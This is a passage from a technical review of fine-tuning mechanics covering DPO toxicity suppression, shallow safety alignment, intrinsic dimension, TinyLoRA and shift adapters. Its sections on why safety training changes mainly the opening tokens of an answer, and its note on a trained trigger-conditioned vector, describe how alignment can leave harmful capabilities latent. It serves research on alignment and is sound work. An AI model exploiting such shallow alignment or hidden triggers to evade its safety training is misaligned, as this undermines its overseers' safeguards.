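As the first section explained, fine-tuning cannot rewrite a ReLU unit that is inactive on all of its data. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) gives the equation for a unit with upstream weights w and readout a in a network with one hidden layer:

dw/dt = −a · (1/n) Σₖ (error on xₖ) · xₖ

The upstream gradient is summed over only the training inputs on which the unit is active. It is zero if the unit is never active, if the readout is zero, or if the network already fits the active examples. The readout's gradient is summed over the same inputs, so if the unit is off for the whole dataset, its incoming weights and readout both stop changing.

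This protection covers only the fine-tuning data. A unit that is silent on all of that data may still fire on other text. In a deeper network, the earlier layers also keep learning through other units, which shifts the activations and can make the silent unit active again.

A loss near its minimum has a similar effect. With squared error, the gradient stops when the predictions match the targets. DPO's gradient never quite reaches zero, but it shrinks. Each pair of answers contributes a gradient proportional to σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the model's margin for the better answer relative to the reference model, multiplied by a constant. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 when m reaches 5. By then the worse answer has become much less likely, and the remaining gradient does little to remove whatever in the network could still produce it.

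Gradient flow may never delete a unit completely. In a two-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope where ordinary ReLUs have none, *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that a unit with non-zero weights keeps them non-zero throughout training. This guarantee is weak because the weights may become so small that relearning the feature takes about as long as learning it from scratch.

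### Features that other data need

Fine-tuning is less likely to erase a feature if some of the fine-tuning examples still require it. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output in two contexts, and its contribution must fall to 0 in one but stay at 1 in the other. No single overall strength f fits both contexts, and the best compromise, f = 0.5, leaves an error of 0.5 in each. If the network can also use a context signal c, which is 1 where the feature should be silent and 0 elsewhere, the contribution becomes f − kc. The only exact solution is then f = 1 and k = 1, so training leaves the feature at its pretrained strength and adds a gate that depends on context.

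The conservation law gives a second example, with balanced weights. A unit with an upstream weight of 1 sends its output to ten places through readouts of 0.316 each. If fine-tuning removes one of those contributions and the data keep the other nine fixed, the upstream weight falls only to 0.974. If the unit had instead served one place through a readout of 1, removing that contribution would have driven both weights to zero. Sharing can therefore preserve a feature that would otherwise disappear.

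The fine-tuning data must contain examples that use the feature, though, or the loss won't penalise losing it. If every example in a narrow dataset requires the feature to be inactive, reducing it everywhere fits the data as well as a context-dependent gate does. Penalising the model for departing from its pretrained behaviour can substitute for examples that use the feature, but only on the kinds of prompt where training applies the penalty. The network also needs a signal that distinguishes contexts where the feature should be active from those where it shouldn't. If pretraining did not supply one, fine-tuning has to build it, which is a form of rewriting.

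### What wears suppression away

Weight decay reduces the imbalance between layers. It subtracts λw₁ and λw₂ from the two equations of motion, so w₁² − w₂² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If the data keep f at 0.1, suppression slowly turns into partial unlearning as the suppressed chain's weights move from (2.98, 0.03) towards (0.32, 0.32), where the balanced chain went directly.

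The speed of this drift depends on the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With plausible fine-tuning values of 0.00001 and 0.01, the imbalance would take about 3.5 million steps to halve, far longer than most fine-tuning lasts. With 0.0003 and 0.1, which are closer to pretraining values, it would halve in about 11,600 steps. Weight decay is therefore more likely to remove imbalances during pretraining, before fine-tuning can make use of them, than to undo suppression afterwards. These figures assume plain gradient descent, and adaptive optimisers do not follow the conservation law exactly.

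Steps of ordinary size also reduce the imbalance between layers. In the two-weight chain, one step with learning rate η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²g². At ηg = 0.01, halving the difference takes about 6,900 steps. Training on small random batches keeps g fluctuating even after the average loss has settled, so a long run can keep reducing the imbalance without weight decay.

Smooth activation functions let some gradient through a closed gate. Many language models use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU, and these give small negative outputs where ReLU gives zero. GELU has a slope of about −0.08 at an input of −1, so a unit that is nominally off still receives some gradient. At −3, the slope is only about −0.01, so much less gradient gets through. A large share of units have negative activations. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports them in 87% of the units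 in GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks (the key and value vectors described earlier) and in about half of those in three larger models.

### Preference training against toxic text

Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment shows how suppression can work in a real language model. They trained a linear classifier on GPT-2 Medium's activations to identify toxic comments, and it was 94% accurate. They then looked for units whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier, and found that many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors influenced the output.

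They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic, for sentences from Wikipedia. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet every weight matrix and vector they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the key and value vectors of the toxic units.

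The shift in activations that kept the toxic units from firing came largely from units in earlier layers that were nominally off. GELU gives such units small negative outputs, which also leave them exposed to further training. Because the outputs are negative, moving the units' value vectors in one direction pushes the running state the opposite way. If 50,000 units each have an activation of −0.1, moving their value vectors by only 0.0002 each produces a combined shift of 1. ReLU units that were off could not have contributed, because their output is zero.

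Lee and colleagues hypothesise that the changes were small and widespread because the training objective penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Other features of the experiment could also explain the result. Training was short, the DPO gradient fades as the margin grows, and the preferred answers were ordinary text that the model had to keep producing. The experiment shows that DPO can suppress toxic text while leaving the toxic units in place, but it does not show which of these causes made the changes small and widespread.

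It also gave too much prominence to the toxic units. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They took each original model and set the activations of selected units to their average values after DPO, a method known as activation patching. If silencing the toxic units explained the effect of DPO, patching those units alone should have reproduced it. Patching the 256 most toxic units in each model gave only part of the reduction:

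| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the reduction from the 256 most toxic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

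The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP units. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the units in each model wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues divide the units that wrote less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the unit's activation was positive or negative before DPO. In these groups, units that point towards toxicity became less active, and units that point away from it became more active. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

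The groups contain only units that moved in the helpful direction, so patching them unsurprisingly works well. Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity in a second experiment, which used no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the units by 1% each, choosing the sign of each change from the direction of the unit's value vector. This matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in toxicity in all four models, though the generated text overlapped somewhat less with reference text. Many slight adjustments to existing units can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

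This pattern resembles the ten-weight chain more than a single closed gate. The evidence still favours gating, because the value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. However, the analysis treats toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2 Medium, many units pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the four groups no longer separated cleanly.

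### Why the opening of an answer changes most

The gradient can also shrink to almost nothing later in an answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety-trained version on harmful requests. The KL divergence between their next-token probabilities fell from about 1.8 near the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on, so safety training had changed how the model began its answers much more than how it continued them.

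Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a theorem that could explain this. It concerns training that minimises the expected harm of a whole answer, plus a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

average over earlier tokens of Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens))

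where yₜ is the token at position t and ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make it more likely. The covariance is large when some of the available tokens lead to much more harm than others. Harm that earlier tokens have already settled is the same for every choice of yₜ, so it cancels, and the effects of later tokens average out. Each position therefore receives gradient only for the difference that its own token makes. If the first k tokens fully determine whether an answer is harmful, every position after k contributes exactly zero.

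Suppose a model's first token starts a refusal half the time. When it doesn't, the second token turns the answer into a refusal 10% of the time, and otherwise the answer is harmful. The gradient on the first token's preference for refusing has size 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. For the second token it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, five times smaller. If the second token never turned the answer into a refusal, its gradient would be zero and training could not make that refusal more likely.

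The theorem treats harm as a fixed function of the finished text, considers one prompt and one reply at a time, and averages over answers that the model itself generates. The gradient on later tokens is exactly zero only if the opening fully determines whether the answer is harmful, which depends on the data and the scoring, not on gradient descent. Some evidence suggests that this condition holds approximately. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut preference data off at various points and found that the signal distinguishing better answers from worse ones is often in the early tokens. When harm depends on a detail late in the answer, the same formula places the gradient on those later tokens.

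The model's output at a position that contributes no gradient can still change, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Young shows that changes driven by the early tokens also affect later ones, but that these effects are uncorrelated with harm after the point where the answer's harmfulness is determined. This could explain the KL divergence of 0.5 that remained late in the answers. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favoured more strongly than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so a good part of the divergence may reflect style. KL divergence alone cannot show how much of it concerns safety.

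Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on answers written in advance, so they need a separate argument. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model tends to continue whatever kind of answer it has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word 0.99, the gradient is 0.99 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one.

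Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives each next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then at most C√(2ε), where C bounds how quickly the model's scores change with its weights. The proof extends this from one training step to K steps by assuming bounded first and second derivatives and a learning rate that shrinks as K grows. Under these conditions, the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities at those positions stay close to the base model's.

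The last condition is quite restrictive because it caps the total distance the weights can travel, however many steps training takes. The theorem does not cover runs that move them further. The near-certainty assumption is also stronger than the evidence supports. In two Llama models, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) equals 1. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, always produces values below 1, so the bound no longer restricts anything. The theorem describes a plausible tendency, but its guarantee applies only to much more predictable text.

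Both theorems concern positions in an answer and do not show which internal features survive. But they explain why a model could keep the features it uses to continue a harmful answer, because training seldom reaches a point where using them affects the loss. To change that, Young proposes an extra penalty whenever the model, partway through a harmful answer, gives too little probability to tokens that begin a refusal. At positions where harm is already settled, the best solution multiplies the base model's odds of refusing by a fixed factor. A factor of 20, for example, raises a probability of 1% to about 17%. This method still amplifies a response the base model already has, so if that response is almost absent, the penalty needed may be impractically large.

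## How few directions fine-tuning needs

The intrinsic-dimension account starts from a measurement of how many directions the weights need to move in during fine-tuning, whereas the implicit-bias and suppression accounts start from the equations of training. If a model can learn a task while its weights move along only a few hundred directions, the update can encode little information about new features, so most of what the task requires must already be in the pretrained weights.

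### Measuring the dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten conditions. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. Any change that keeps the ten sums the same still gives a solution, so the solutions form a space of 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10, the number of conditions that training has to satisfy.

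Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the answer by restricting training. They write the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. θ₀ and P stay frozen. Gradient descent trains only z, which starts at zero so that the network starts out unchanged. The experimenter repeats this with longer and longer z until performance reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves, and that length is the measured dimension, d₉₀. In the toy problem, solutions first appear at d = 10, as they should. Li and colleagues settled on 90% because the dimension needed to match full performance varied widely and could come close to D.

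A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 adjustable numbers to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the number needed (d₉₀) differed by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundant ways to solve the same problem. When Li and colleagues gave the 50,000 training images random labels, a larger network needed about 190,000 numbers to memorise them, or 3.8 per label.

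These figures are estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that they depend on the optimiser, which can fail to find a solution that a subspace contains, and on how close to full performance counts as success. In its experiments, networks with most weights pruned away often reached a low loss with fewer trainable numbers than random subspaces needed, so choosing directions better can reduce how many are needed.

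### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method with pretrained weights as θ₀. They also gave each layer a trainable scale, which they counted towards d. Their two tasks were MRPC, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (about 3,700 training examples), and QQP, judging the same for pairs of questions (about 363,000).

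| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC | d₉₀ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, and its 207 numbers also had to train a new output layer.

The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. On a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50%, a model can meet that threshold with about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing, and the last quarter may take many more directions.

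To see where the low dimension comes from, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured d₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining, even though the model never trained on those tasks during that time. They set each checkpoint's threshold from its own score after full fine-tuning, and later checkpoints scored higher, so an easier target cannot explain the fall. Larger models also tended to have a lower d₉₀, but that comparison used published models with different pretraining methods, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

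*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A pretrained bert-tiny needed between 0.43% and 0.62% of its 413,314 adjustable weights to learn to classify sentence sentiment, whereas two small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32% of theirs. The small networks' architectures differed from bert-tiny's, so pretraining may account for only part of the gap.

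A low dimension d also limits overfitting. Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that the error rate on new data exceeds that on m training examples by at most a constant times √(d/m). For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(d/m) is 0.24, but it would be in the hundreds if d were the full number of weights. They acknowledge that the proof covers only models trained inside the subspace. Nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a subspace, and the evidence on full fine-tuning below suggests that it usually uses many more directions.

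### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number of directions much lower. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

V and U hold the r strongest input and output singular directions of W, and Σ holds their strengths. The Pᵢ are fixed random r × r matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. The main experiments use r = 2. Each adapter then projects its input onto the matrix's two strongest input directions, mixes the two resulting values, and writes the result along the two strongest output directions. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices of this kind, so when training adjusts only 13 numbers, many matrices have to share each number.

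They trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. In a second experiment they trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Share of full gain |
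|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – | 37.2 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | – | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% | 55.0 | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The maths-specialised model had more room to improve but needed more trained parameters to do so, so thirteen is far from universal. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

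They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Their GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this fine-tuning support the idea. The score is 76% in the first experiment and 88.2%, taken from earlier work, in the second. If a different evaluation set-up alone can add 12 points, much of the 15-point gain from training 13 numbers may have come from presenting answers better.

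Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few trained parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in the training signal. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so four answers to each of 7,500 problems over three passes supply at most 90,000 bits. A written solution contains much more information, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right, and supervised training cannot separate the parts that matter from the rest.

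This explanation is incomplete. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. That signal is much denser than a reward, yet the adapters reached training rewards about 10% higher than with reinforcement learning. The source of the text may therefore matter more than the density of the signal. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate someone else's solutions, while reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation adjust answers the model already produces.

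### What 208 bits can specify

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so training can choose among at most 2²⁰⁸ (about 4 × 10⁶²) different updates. That is too few to encode much arbitrary content. Suppose the fine-tuning data consisted of 300 yes-or-no answers decided by coin flips after pretraining had finished. Any given update would match all 300 with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one of the available updates would match them all is at most 2²⁰⁸ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹².

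An arbitrary new feature would take even more bits to specify. A unit in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 inputs, so the signs of its incoming weights alone would take 3,584 bits, 17 times the size of the 208-bit update. An update that small can select or adjust computations that the pretrained weights already support, but it cannot specify a complex new one. The random matrices in TinyLoRA add no knowledge of mathematics, so the skill has to come almost entirely from pretraining.

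A few bits cannot specify many new features, so counting bits supports the view that fine-tuning reuses existing ones. But it cannot show that the old features survived intact, which matters for telling suppression from unlearning. An update with a very short description can still destroy many features. For example, setting every weight in layer 10 to zero erases every feature that the layer computes. A short update could also rotate many features at once if the rotation followed a simple rule.

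Zhu and colleagues turn the size of an update into a guarantee about new problems. Leaving out smaller terms, their theorem states that with high probability

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the size of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. The proof extends the coin-flip argument: a short update has few alternatives, so it is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. The guarantee holds however the researchers found the update, which let them first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA and then distil it into a TinyLoRA student. The student, based on Qwen3.5-4B, had 3,984 trained numbers. They rounded each to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

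For mathematics, C was 7,726 and m was 456,285, which gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points, or about 11 with the smaller terms included. For an update 14,796 times as large, the average for the students' teachers, the same formula gives a penalty of more than 900 points, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students' guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy.

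An update of under a kilobyte can also improve performance on unseen problems outside maths. The largest gain was on database queries, where the original model scored about 5% and answers had to follow a strict format, so learning the format may explain much of that gain.

### Few directions, many weights

Fine-tuning with a measured dimension of 207 can still change nearly every weight, because the random matrix in Li and colleagues' method spreads each trained number across the whole network. The weights may also have to move much further than in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the output has to change by a small amount c, and its gradient with respect to the network's D weights is g. If the network is nearly linear over this range, the shortest weight change that works has length c/‖g‖. A random subspace of d dimensions captures about √(d/D) of the gradient's length, so the shortest change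 inside it is about √(D/d) times as long. With 300 million weights and 300 random directions, that is a factor of about 1,000.

Almost all of this movement is at right angles to the gradient and contributes nothing to the task. Random-subspace training can succeed only if most of these sideways changes are harmless. *Neural Thickets* (2026) offers a similar explanation, citing evidence that a few directions account for most of the reward improvement during fine-tuning. Since the remaining directions matter little, many different updates work, and a random subspace is likely to contain one of them. The measurement therefore counts the conditions an update must meet, as in the toy problem, and does not measure how many features changed.

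TinyLoRA is closer to gating because it reuses each matrix's strongest directions. But it can also mix them, sending a signal from one input direction to an output direction that was previously paired with a different input direction. These directions need not align with individual features either, so we can't tell from TinyLoRA's design alone whether an adapter gates features or rewrites them.

### What full fine-tuning writes

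Full fine-tuning may not learn a task in few dimensions, even if the model could. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and computed the singular values of each resulting matrix.

Random-matrix theory predicts that the singular values of a purely random update will stay below a sharp upper edge, so values well above that edge indicate systematic change. Abro and Tahir estimate the noise level from the median singular value and discard everything below a cutoff, which is 2.858 times the median for a square matrix. In the one Llama matrix they show in detail, 30 of 3,072 singular values exceeded the cutoff, and the rest closely matched the prediction for noise.

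Discarding the noise-like part of every matrix, a spectral cutoff, preserved 97.3% of the models' fine-tuned scores on the tasks they had trained on. That figure alone is weak evidence because it includes whatever the models could do before fine-tuning. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the originals preserved 97.5%. The two methods differed more on benchmarks outside the training task. Where fine-tuning had improved scores by at least three points, the cutoff preserved 73% of the improvement and averaging preserved 56%. Where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least three points, the cutoff recovered 81% of the loss and averaging recovered 76%.

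In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%, and removing the noise-like part of the update recovered about 88% of the loss. Most of the damage could therefore be undone while keeping the update's strongest directions. But the repair requires a copy of the original weights, so it does not show that the damaged model still contained the ability in a form it could easily recover.

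The split into signal and noise is also imperfect. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that the cutoff would remove a useful change spread thinly over many directions. Strong directions can also be harmful. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters on maths problems paired with the worked reasoning for other problems. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%, and the adapters' strongest singular directions caused most of the drop. Heavily compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%. The strongest directions may carry whatever was most consistent in the training data, including bad reasoning.

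A change can have low rank without having a low intrinsic dimension. Specifying 30 singular directions in an 8,192 × 3,072 matrix takes about 337,000 numbers. That is only 1.3% of the number of entries in the matrix, but about 26,000 times the 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trained for an entire model. Full fine-tuning seems to concentrate its systematic changes in relatively few directions per matrix without coming close to the minimum number of parameters that a task requires.

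### Dependence on the task and the model

David and colleagues compressed trained LoRA adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss on held-out data. For maths on Qwen2.5-7B, this took 0.41 bits per adapter value. A rank-16 adapter for that model has about 40 million values, so the file was around 2 megabytes, compared with 26 bytes for the 13-number TinyLoRA update. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes from supervised training and the second from reinforcement learning, and a better compression method might shrink the file further. But it suggests that ordinary training spreads its result over far more of the adapter than the task needs.

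The required size also depended on the model. The same maths data took 1.03 bits per value on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two and a half times as much as on the general version. Of the three tasks, tagging financial reports needed the smallest file on six of the seven models, but maths needed a smaller one on Qwen2.5-7B. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on both the dataset and the model. It measures how far a particular model starts from what the data require, and it can be high even for a model that has learned a great deal about the subject.

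When David and colleagues added more distinct examples but kept the amount of training fixed, the model needed a larger update. Facts that the model cannot infer should require an especially large one. Storing 10,000 such facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers, takes about 100,000 bits, nearly 500 times the capacity of the 13-number update. The model could still reuse its features to recognise the questions and write the answers, but fine-tuning would have to add the association between each question and its answer.

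## What a small update does inside the network

Counting directions or bits gives an upper limit on how much new content a fine-tuning update can hold, but it does not show how the update changes the network's activations. Gröger and colleagues, whose constant vectors came close to pure gating in the first section, measure that change directly. They compare hidden states (the activations each layer passes to the next) before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much of the difference is the same for every input.

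### Splitting the change

Let F(x) be the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's hidden state on input x. It splits into two parts,

F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F̄ + R(x)

where F̄ is the average change over all inputs and R(x) is the remainder for this input. Because R averages to zero, the squared lengths, or energies, add up exactly:

average of ‖F(x)‖² = ‖F̄‖² + average of ‖R(x)‖²

If fine-tuning changes one hidden state by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1), the average change F̄ is (3, 0). This shared part accounts for 90% of the energy (the total squared length of the changes), and each change has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it.

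The same split works at a single weight matrix. LoRA adds ΔW z(x), where z(x) is the matrix's input. With μ as the average of z(x) over held-out inputs,

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first term is a constant vector, so an experimenter can delete either term from a trained adapter and test what remains.

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on 26 benchmarks, using 18 models from seven families. Seventeen of the benchmarks are tasks with labelled answers, from sentiment classification to graduate-level exam questions. The other nine are behaviours: four traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate; three transformations, such as returning the last word of the prompt; and two arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table.

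On the tasks, the average cosine to the shared part was 0.91, and the shared part held 83% of the energy. The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because a LoRA with random weights already reached 0.84. Hidden states probably have a large component in common, so even an arbitrary matrix would turn them into similar vectors. Deleting one part at a time is more informative:

| Benchmarks | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept without it |
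|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Maps | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the two figures add up to well over 100%, so the parts are partly redundant and neither is necessary for most of the gain. The shared part matters more on the traits.

The 61% also depends on how the shared part is defined. Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at every position. When they removed separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, LoRA kept 84% of its gain. When they estimated one average over all prompt positions, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain and the remainder kept 93%, which reverses the order of which part keeps more. The evidence that a constant push is usually sufficient is stronger than the evidence that LoRA depends on it, which is mixed.

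### Checks without the low-rank limit

To check whether LoRA's low rank had forced its changes to look alike, Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices on the traits and transformations without the rank limit. The resulting updates had a median stable rank of 47, so their strength was spread over many directions. The shared part still held 95% of the energy of what these updates added, compared with 90% for LoRA. A high-rank update can therefore add almost the same vector to every input.

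However, the shared part alone kept only 69% of the unconstrained update's gain on the traits, compared with 87% for LoRA. The input-dependent remainder held just 5% of the energy but evidently accounted for a larger share of the gain.

Full fine-tuning produced a cosine of 0.90 and an energy share of 81% on the tasks, close to LoRA's figures. Because it changes every weight, the researchers could not delete one part of the update in the same way. The similar figures suggest that full fine-tuning also moves most inputs in a common direction, but the random-weight comparison makes them weak evidence about what its gains depend on.

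*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between weight changes and activation changes. This gives a general reason to expect the two to resemble each other, although the equivalence may break down for large updates.

### One constant vector per layer

The constant vectors in the first section came from a shift adapter, which adds one trained vector to each layer's output at every position. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has about 43,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

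The shift adapter matched LoRA's mean accuracy of about 0.745 on the 17 tasks, while full fine-tuning reached only 0.718. Full fine-tuning ran for 500 steps in low-precision arithmetic, so a longer or better-tuned run might have done better.

The shift adapter and LoRA also seem to improve the models in similar ways. The cosine similarity between the shift and LoRA's shared part was 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA. When one method fixed a wrong answer, the other fixed it too 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two runs of the same method agreed about as often as the two methods did.

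### How a constant push can act as a gate

A shift adapter computes nothing from the input, so any difference between its effects on two prompts must come from the frozen network.

Suppose a later ReLU unit has incoming weights (1, 2) and bias −4. On hidden states (3, 0) and (1, 0), its values before the ReLU are −1 and −3, so it is off for both. Adding the push (0, 1) to the hidden state raises this value by 2 on every input, so the unit outputs 1 on the first state and stays off on the second. Another unit, with weights (1, −2) and no bias, outputs 3 and 1 before the push and 1 and 0 after it. The push turns the first unit on for the first input and the second unit off for the second input, without changing either unit's weights.

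Smooth activation functions make these changes gradual. If the hidden state h(x) shifts by a small amount δ, the output of the later layers changes by approximately J(h(x))δ, where J(h(x)) is the matrix of those layers' slopes at h(x). The slopes vary with the input, so the same δ has different effects on different inputs.

A constant push δ can also gate attention. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier token to determine how much information to take from it. Leaving aside scaling and position, the push changes the score of token j by (W_Q δ) · kⱼ, where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries and kⱼ is the token's key. Tokens whose keys match W_Q δ then receive more attention. If no such token is present, the push has little effect through this route.

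In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they always added the vector at the last token, the model followed the conditional rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Restoring the original queries at that token in every layer made the trigger ineffective. They describe this as preliminary evidence that the vector works through attention.

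The gating account is still an interpretation of the shift-adapter results. Gröger and colleagues did not record which units crossed their thresholds. They also did not check whether deeper units, where the effect of the push depends on the input, still detected the same properties of the text.

The effect of scaling the push fits the account. On the four traits, the score for following the target behaviour was 0.43 at the trained strength, but only 0.08 at half strength and 0.14 at double strength. Units crossing thresholds could produce this pattern, but so could a small change in the first word that commits the model to a different kind of answer.

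### Fewer layers left to do the work

If later layers make a constant push depend on the input, the push should work less well near the output, where few layers remain. Cai, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), using models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They froze the original model and trained constant vectors to make it imitate the fine-tuned one. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. A vector at a single layer worked well in the lower and middle layers but much less well near the output, even though it received gradients of similar size there.

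They then replaced the constant with Bσ(Ah), where h is the hidden state, A and B are trained, and σ is a gating function. With rank one, the push still has a single direction, but its strength can vary between tokens. This improved performance at all four late layers they tested, while a constant version with the same number of parameters did not. The explicit gate therefore helps where little of the network remains to gate the push. This is some of the best evidence for the interpretation.

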